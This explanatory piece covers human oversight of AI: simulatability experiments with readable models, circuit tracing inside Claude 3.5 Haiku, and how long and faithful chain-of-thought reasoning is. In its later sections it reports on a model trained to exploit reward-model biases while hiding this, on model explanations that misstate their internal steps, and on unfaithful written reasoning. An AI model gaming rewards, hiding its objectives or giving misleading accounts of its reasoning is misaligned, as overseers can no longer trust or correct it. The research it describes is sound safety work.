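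These duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Automated trading is not on the list of high-risk uses, but the two failures are a useful test of the approach.

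Article 14 does not require an overseer to follow every step, and a person can learn a system's limits before using it. An overseer at the fund company could have known that the selling program ignored prices. The requirement for a stop button is harder to apply, because the button works only if someone presses it in time. It could have saved Knight most of its loss, but only an automatic stop is fast enough for a price fall that lasts 413 milliseconds. With AI agents, the delay before anyone notices a problem can be much longer. In 2026, companies discovered some of their agents' actions only days or months later.

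Stopping a system also does not always leave it in a safe state. When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the firm still held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which it had to close at whatever prices the market offered.

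## Experiments on whether people can follow small, readable models

A trader may know exactly what rule a program follows and still be too slow to stop it. Researchers can remove the time pressure by giving people a small, readable model and asking them to work out its answers. People can follow very small models, but a few more inputs or definitions slow them down or cause mistakes. This suggests that unreadable parts are not the only obstacle to following machine reasoning. People who can see how a model works are also sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes than people who can't.

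### Three readable ways to price an apartment

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment, this gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000.

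A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. In an invented tree for the same market, the first question is whether the apartment is larger than 1,000 square feet, and the next is whether it has more than one bathroom. For the apartment above, both answers are no, and the predicted price is $700,000.

A rule list is a series of rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the answer. This one always agrees with the tree:

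1. If the apartment is larger than 1,000 square feet and has more than one bathroom, the price is $2,000,000.
2. If it is larger than 1,000 square feet, the price is $1,250,000.
3. If it has more than one bathroom, the price is $1,000,000.
4. Otherwise, the price is $700,000.

A reader pricing the same apartment has to reject three rules before reaching the fourth, whereas the tree needs only two questions.

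All three models are simulatable, meaning a person can work out each one's output from its input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that the person must be able to go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers have no standard test for this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while other studies measure how far a person's answer is from the model's.

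### Lipton's argument about size

Lipton argues that a large enough model of any kind stops being simulatable, even though people often call linear models, trees and rule lists interpretable and neural networks opaque. A person computing one prediction from a linear model with 10,000 inputs would have to do 10,000 multiplications, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. They could work through a toy neural network with twenty weights in a few minutes. Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is vague, but human capacity is so limited that the exact cut-off makes little difference for very large models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, likewise counts a neural network with a single unit as simulatable, but not a system with too many rules.

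Decision trees complicate the argument because a tree can be huge while each prediction uses only a small part of it. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million endpoints. At ten seconds per question or endpoint, someone could work out one prediction in just over three minutes, but would need nearly a year and a half of full-time work to read the endpoints alone. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

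His argument shows that readable form is not enough, because a person who works through the toy network may still not know what its weights mean. It does not show that readable form is useless. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

Readers can misinterpret even a linear model. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This could happen if the people most at risk were also the most likely to get vaccinated. The weight on vaccination is easy to read, but a reader who takes it to measure the vaccine's effect will be misled.

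### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested 3,800 people in four experiments. In the first, four groups had a model that predicted apartment prices, and a fifth had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only bathrooms and size, and others had one that used all eight facts. For each model, about half the people could see the weights and the rest saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference between these four groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

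Participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

People who could see the two-input model were clearly best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight weights of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned to compare these last two groups, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment. Both visible models had the same readable form, and nobody had to answer within seconds, so the result suggests that size alone can make a model hard to follow. Eight inputs are more than most people can hold in short-term memory. But the eight-input model also had a confusing negative weight on the total number of rooms, so size may not be the whole explanation.

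Being able to follow the model did not make people rely on it significantly more. The researchers had expected people who saw the two-input model to stay closer to its prices than people with the hidden eight-input model stayed to theirs. In the first experiment, people with the visible model did report more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All the models helped people price ordinary apartments, but on average people would have done better by copying their model's predictions.

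The third experiment used a different measure of reliance, called "weight of advice". Participants first priced every apartment themselves, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their estimates. Someone who moved from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicted $1,000,000 had gone halfway, a weight of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

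### When visible workings hid a mistake

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not, even though the weight explains the error.

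| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible workings make people worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

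The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. At New York prices, the two-input model predicted $1,190,000, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. People with no model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one. Among those with a model, people who saw its workings made worse estimates than people who did not, although their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction.

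Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights had often just calculated the model's high price themselves. The fourth experiment removed that step and the harm remained, so anchoring on one's own calculation cannot fully explain it. The effect of the warning is consistent with distraction but does not prove it, because the warning could also help people who had noticed the unusual layout but assumed that such a precise formula must have accounted for it.

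Seeing the model's weights did help the researchers find its mistakes. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartments around that error. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Readable weights may be more useful for finding in advance where a model will fail than for judging its predictions one by one.

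The participants were lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they lost no money by overpricing an apartment. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom home, even without seeing the model's weights. The study also doesn't compare readable workings with unreadable ones, because people with a hidden model saw no workings at all. It therefore tests whether readable form is enough, but not how much worse people would do with the weights of a neural network.

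### What slows people down in a set of rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much different kinds of complexity hinder readers. They used decision sets, which are collections of rules from which a reader picks the one that fits the case. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that readers could not rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might recommend vegetables or grains for an alien that is calm in sunny weather.

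Participants answered three kinds of question. They worked out a recommendation from a set of rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers asked them to put accuracy first and speed second, and timed the correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
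|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts separately, by name, instead of writing them out where needed | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Adding new concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra lines and extra items had significant effects in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of decision sets, also found that new lines and new concepts slow people down much more than repetition does.

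Going from two lines to ten therefore added about nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The difference may come partly from the experiment's design, because a reader could skip any line that did not fit the alien but had to use every concept to reach the answer. This matches Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction. Extra lines and extra concepts both make the model bigger, but extra concepts also make the calculation longer.

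Separate definitions slowed people down, which is surprising because mathematicians state lemmas separately to make long proofs easier to read. In this experiment, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. Familiarity may also matter. Lage and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work through a program faster.

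None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People seem to have avoided mistakes by taking longer, which they could do because they had no strict deadline. In pilot studies, when the researchers set time limits or asked for quick answers, accuracy fell sharply and people rushed to answer before time ran out. If people had to decide quickly, the complexity that added seconds in the table would probably cause errors instead.

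The accuracy results also apply only to people who could already do the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed may have been rushing to get paid, so the exclusions don't show that most people can't follow a few rules. The longest decision set had ten lines, not counting any definitions, so the study provides little evidence about rule sets with hundreds or thousands of lines. Newer studies are often deliberately small. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and used only one game and one tree to reduce the mental effort.

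### Tables, trees, rules and weights

The same model can be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. The four rules for apartment prices also fit in a decision table, which has a row for each combination of conditions:

| Larger than 1,000 square feet? | More than one bathroom? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $2,000,000 |
| Yes | No | $1,250,000 |
| No | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No | No | $700,000 |

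*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these forms on a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. A 1992 experiment, however, found that people preferred trees to tables for games. Tables also grow quickly. A table that listed every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would need 1,024 rows.

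Later research has not found a form that is always best. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants used linear weights, a decision tree, or both to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six inputs. Across 27,600 trials, weights helped most with the wines, whose inputs had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, whose inputs did not. People were significantly less accurate when they had to remember the tree than when they could look at it.

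The weights and trees in that study were simplified approximations of the network. A participant could follow one perfectly and still predict the network's answer wrongly, because the approximation did not always give the same answer as the network. People who read a simplified version of a neural network may therefore understand a slightly different model.

Rawshan and colleagues agree with Lage and colleagues that saying what would change an answer is harder than working the answer out. With the linear price model, for example, a reader can find the price of a one-bathroom apartment with one multiplication, an addition and a subtraction, but has to solve the equation backwards to find how small the apartment must be to cost $1,000,000 (910 square feet). In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, people took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on questions about changes than on simple predictions,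 and got more of them wrong.

People with different professional training may prefer different forms of readable model. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four short formulas and rules for judging loans and detecting fraud. Participants correctly identified which way a condition pushed the prediction in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, whichever form they saw. These scores are encouraging, but this task is easier than calculating the whole prediction. People who worked in finance or risk chose a plain rule about the direction of each effect in 57 per cent of assessments, while AI researchers chose forms that add up points in 72 per cent.

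Someone may predict a model's answers well without knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this with time series, which are measurements taken one after another. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's outputs correctly, but only 12 of them could state its rule. Nine gave a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In another group, whose explanations were 85 per cent correct, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only eight of them predicted at least 80 per cent of the outputs correctly. These numbers are small, and some participants may have understood the rule without being able to state it.

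## Tracing a single answer inside a language model

The models in these experiments had labelled parts, such as a weight for each bathroom. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses what any of them stands for. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a way to find units that people can name inside such a model and trace how they lead to one word of its output. People can read the results, but a trained researcher needs an hour or more to do so for each word.

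### Why single neurons mean little

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, for example from a person's name to a later "she". The second, a multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, which each combine many inputs into one number, called an activation.

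A person could record every activation and still learn little, because it is hard to tell what a neuron represents. One method is to collect the inputs on which a neuron is most active and look for what they have in common. This worked for some neurons in image-recognition networks, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. They suspect that one reason is superposition, in which a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

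An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1's activation is −0.5, the text could be about tax or rain. Testing for a concept requires multiplying both activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. For a text about cats, the test for cats gives 1 and the other two tests give −0.5, so ignoring negative results leaves only cats. A text about both cats and tax gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests find both concepts at half strength. But a text about all three gives 0 and 0, the same as a text about none of them, so the arrangement works only if few concepts are present at once.

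### Smolensky's two levels

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that the units of a neural network belong to a level below that of concepts, and that a concept is a pattern of activity across many units. In his view, symbols and rules describe the same system more coarsely and are approximately right, just as Newton's mechanics is approximately right about objects that obey quantum mechanics.

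He illustrated this with coffee. Subtracting a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as a hot brown liquid in the shape of a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern for something dry and granular. The symbol "coffee" covers a family of similar patterns, and no single pattern matches it exactly.

Other philosophers doubted that networks contained even approximate symbols. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They argued that no separate part or state of the network stood for any one statement, because every weight helped to store them all.

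If Smolensky is right, a reader who finds no meaning in a network's smallest units can look for it in larger ones, much as an engineer groups transistors into binary digits. Grouping the network's units will be inexact, however. If no meaningful larger units exist, examining the network at a different scale won't help the reader follow its reasoning.

### A readable substitute for the model

Ameisen and colleagues look for patterns instead of studying neurons one by one. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using its own units, called features. Each feature measures how strongly one pattern is present, and its value is set to zero below a threshold. Training rewards the transcoder for accurate copies and penalises it for using many features at once. Many of the resulting features match something a person can name, such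 as Texas or a request for an acronym.

The researchers focused most closely on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The largest transcoder they built for it had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its copies of the model's internal activity were off by about 22 per cent on a standard measure. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Naming all 30 million by hand would take 42 years of full-time work at ten seconds each, so they name only the features that matter for the prompt they are studying.

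The researchers then build a "replacement model", which uses the features in place of the neurons. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, although the test left out easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns from the original and add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match does not show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

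With the corrected version, they draw an attribution graph for one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow between two nodes shows how much one contributes to the other:

contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, and from a "capital" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 3 and 2. If a third feature contributes −1, the total is 4, and a reader can see that "Texas" contributed most.

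Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, along all paths, and drops the weakest. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the input to the important nodes each version of the graph still accounts for:

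| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Other pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Reading 20,000 arrows at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours. The researchers therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers can group them if all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

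Finally, researchers test the graph by changing the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes only the substitute model.

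### How the model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because people know what the right answer is and how they would find it themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues find features working along several paths at once. One path finds the last digit, and the others estimate the size of the sum more or less precisely. In simplified form:

| Path | What it detects in the numbers | How it combines them | What it concludes |
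|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | Near 36 plus near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

The labels in the second row stand for ranges, so they don't have to add up exactly. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

The middle step works like a memorised addition table. The model needs it because a feature that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose a feature should be active whenever a + b = 5. Let its input, measured from the threshold, be f(a) + g(b). Then

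[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing features, setting each to the negative of its usual value. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit from the other paths. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The readable account of this calculation is roughly right but wrong in a detail.

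Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the researchers found different steps in the graph. Although the arithmetic in the model's explanation is correct, anyone relying on it to follow the model's reasoning would be misled in this case.

### Symbols that fit approximately

The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no sum. One is a reference list that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature does the same job in very different texts, which is good evidence that at least one part of the network corresponds to a nameable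 step.

Other results fit Smolensky's story about coffee. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders tend to produce even more specific features, so the number of units in the description depends partly on the tool. They also leave less error, which suggests that some of the mismatch between features and model comes from the tool, though nobody knows how much would remain with a perfect transcoder.

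A coarse description can also reproduce an answer exactly without describing how someone reached it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles that require working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They took a correct program for each puzzle, had a language model propose edits to a few lines, and kept only the edited programs that gave the same wrong answer as a particular person.

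This worked for 49 per cent of about 7,400 wrong answers, with fewer than three edits on average, and for about half of the mistakes made by language models. These programs are far easier to read than an attribution graph. But at least half of the distinct wrong answers that could be matched to a program matched two or more, and LeGris and colleagues do not claim to describe how the solvers arrived at their rules. The school method is a program of this kind for the sum.

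### What the graphs leave out

Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" back to a feature that is active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts like this one.

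Explaining attention would add many more units. The strength of attention between two positions depends on pairs of features, one at each position. If 235 features are active at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs to consider.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When someone asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

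The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one may matter just as much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a reader would have to know why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. The researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of the 30 million to add.

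### A year of work for a thousand words

In the researchers' experience, a trained reader may see the main mechanisms in a graph in ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

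Each graph explains one token. A thousand-word answer has about 1,333 tokens, so studying every graph would take a researcher 8 to 16 months of full-time work at one to two hours per graph, or two years at three hours. Reading the answer takes about four minutes at the average speed Brysbaert reports.

This estimate assumes that graphs don't become harder to read as the text grows, which understates the work because longer prompts produce larger graphs. It also assumes that every token needs its own graph, which overstates the work because many tokens are predictable and neighbouring graphs overlap. For example, when the model wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active before the second line began, and they appear in the graphs for both "rabbit" and the earlier word "like". A researcher who knew which ten tokens decided an answer might need only 10 to 20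 hours, but finding those tokens also takes time.

If the success rate for prompts also held for tokens, about 1,000 of the 1,333 tokens would remain unexplained after this work. The figures describe a small model and date from March 2025, so tracing may take less effort now. It would have to become much faster before anyone could trace an answer while deciding whether to rely on it.

### Readable units in large numbers

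Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that size alone makes a network's inferences opaque. He considers five properties that people have blamed for this opacity: networks are large, use continuous numbers, combine them nonlinearly, contain units with no defined meaning, and learn from small batches of data in a particular order. To test each property, he adds it to a model that people already find transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

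People can follow small decision trees, even though these are nonlinear. They can also easily follow small naive Bayes classifiers, which use continuous numbers and add up evidence from each input separately. Both become too hard to follow if they are large enough, as Lipton also argued. Søgaard concludes that size is the only one of the five properties that can by itself prevent experts from saying why a model gave its output.

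The attribution graphs partly support him. After researchers name the features, they still have to prune and group them, and each reduction leaves something out. For the prompts where the method works, the main obstacle to a full account is the number of units. The speed of the computation matters less, because researchers can rerun a prompt and study it for as long as they like.

Søgaard's test adds one property at a time, so it misses difficulties that arise only when two properties are combined. Superposition seems to be one of these. Anyone can disentangle three concepts in two neurons with a pencil, and a large model with one labelled neuron for each concept would at least have readable parts. Researchers had to train a transcoder because the model is both large and full of overlapping concepts. Even with the transcoder, the error nodes and the missing attention steps remain unreadable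 whatever the size of the graph. Finding readable units has turned part of the representation problem into a granularity problem and left the rest unsolved.

### Letting programs do the reading

Because there are so many units, some researchers have language models label them. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates a neuron, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. They scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the actual activations. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for their features but generally found human labels more reliable.

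Human labels can be wrong too. After looking at examples of text, the researchers thought the feature meant "the sum ends in 5", when it meant "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They could correct the label because they had measured the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No complete list of inputs exists for features about harm or refusal, so mistakes there are harder to find, whoever writes the labels.

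Programs already produce graphs faster than people study them. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing models with public weights, along with graphs it had not yet analysed, and invited others to look for interesting mechanisms in them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later brought together researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, to replicate and extend the method. Anthropic expects that people may need AI's help to understand the thousands of words that models now write as they reason. A program that summarised each graph would save readers most of the hours they spend studying it, but they would have to trust a summary they had no time to check.

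### Questioning the model instead

Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, doubt that it will be practical to base trust in AI solely on inspecting its internal workings. They point out that people cannot inspect one another's neurons either, and often invent reasons for what they have done without realising it. People instead judge whether to trust one another by asking questions, changing the assumptions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI systems in the same way throughout their use, while keeping internal analysis for safety and research.

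This suits a user who wants to know whether 95 is the right answer, because they can check the sum without knowing how the model found it. It is less useful for finding out how the model works. If the model described the school method every time someone asked, its explanations would be consistent but wrong about how it added the numbers. Chater and Myers accept that a system could pass all such checks while deceiving the person who asks.

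Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose answers about its own behaviour would have been unreliable. A team including Sam Marks had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning this. One feature, which represented those biases, was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the features related to this bias, the chance of such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

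Looking for one feature across a hundred prompts takes far less reading than tracing every token of an answer, so readable units can be useful even when nobody can read them all. However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew what Marks's team had trained the model to do, and they had trained their transcoder on documents that described the biases. They warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters in an ordinary safety check.

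## Written reasoning too long for its readers

Before a language model answers a hard question, it writes out steps in ordinary words, such as trying a small case or rechecking a calculation. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Each step is a sentence that a person can read and judge without special tools. But the whole text can be far too long to read, and it does not always describe the computation that led to the answer.

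### Why models write so much

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this allows longer calculations. While a model computes one token, results pass only upwards through its layers. If a model has 80 layers and each can do one step, it cannot complete a calculation of 200 steps, each depending on the one before, while producing a single token. But it can write down an intermediate result, which goes back in at the bottom layer, and continue from there, using the text as memory much as a person uses paper for long division.

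Korbak and colleagues infer that models have to use their chains of thought for sufficiently hard tasks. They expect the text to be readable by default, because models learn to write from human language, but stress that some of the relevant reasoning may be missing from it.

By 2022 researchers had found that models gave better answers when prompted to work step by step. Companies later trained "reasoning models" to do this at length. In this training, a model attempts many problems, and working that ends in a correct answer becomes more likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, note that the rewarded working often contains more tokens. This can happen even if length is not rewarded directly. For example, if models that check their answers twice are right more often, the training favours checking twice. The small Qwen3 models in their study wrote from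 dozens of steps to a little over a hundred with the reasoning mode off, and from hundreds to more than a thousand with it on.

### Forty-one weeks of reading

About three months before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros it concerns lie on the line where Riemann expected them all to be, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens.

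At three quarters of a word per token and Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, the reading time is

31,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 238 ≈ 97,700 minutes ≈ 1,630 hours,

or about 41 forty-hour weeks. At 130 words a minute, the slower rate from tests in which readers had to spot a wrong word, it is nearly 75 weeks.

This calculation treats the output as ordinary English, but the agents also wrote hundreds of Python scripts and a lot of mathematics. Code and formulas usually contain fewer words per token, and people read them more slowly. The calculation also leaves out everything the agents read, including 54 research papers, and any time a reader would need to look things up or reread passages.

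According to Anthropic's announcement, in the second session Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate copies of the model with their own tasks. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* reports that the whole session took 54 hours over three calendar days, with a final draft after about 38. Reading all 31 million tokens of output would take about 30 times as long as that session. The ratio for that session alone is lower, because the tokens also include the first session, in which Claude tried 650 ideas without success.

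Nobody had to read the full output to check the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the paper Claude wrote, and two outside experts examined it. The version Anthropic published has 33 pages before its references, while the full output would fill about 46,500 pages at 500 words a page. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the result using a more intuitive approach and extended it, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*.

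A proof contains its own evidence, so a reader who accepts every step doesn't need to know about the 650 failed ideas in its history. Most of the advice people ask language models for can't be checked this way. If a model recommends one job applicant over another, no short proof shows that it was right, and its written reasoning may be the only sign of what the recommendation depended on.

### Readable text and faithful text

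A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. It can have one property without the other. A model might write a clear argument for answer B when it chose B because the question mentioned that an expert favoured it. Another might record its steps accurately in a shorthand that people can't read. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) therefore propose that companies report the two separately.

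Some models' written reasoning has started to become harder to read. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues, who saw leading reasoning models depart from standard English and use words in ways that look unnatural to people. When OpenAI described a case in which its agents misbehaved, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from their reasoning.

Training a model for correct answers may make its written reasoning harder to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares several ways of training the same model. Rewarding only correct answers lowered its legibility score by 2.1 points, while rewarding only faithfulness raised it by 1.5. Both changes are small, given that good versions of the model score about 94, and the scores came from another language model.

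Text can also be hard to follow even when every sentence is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts repetition and backtracking as well as length. When a model backtracks, a reader may follow an argument for ten pages before finding that the model has abandoned it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also measures coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

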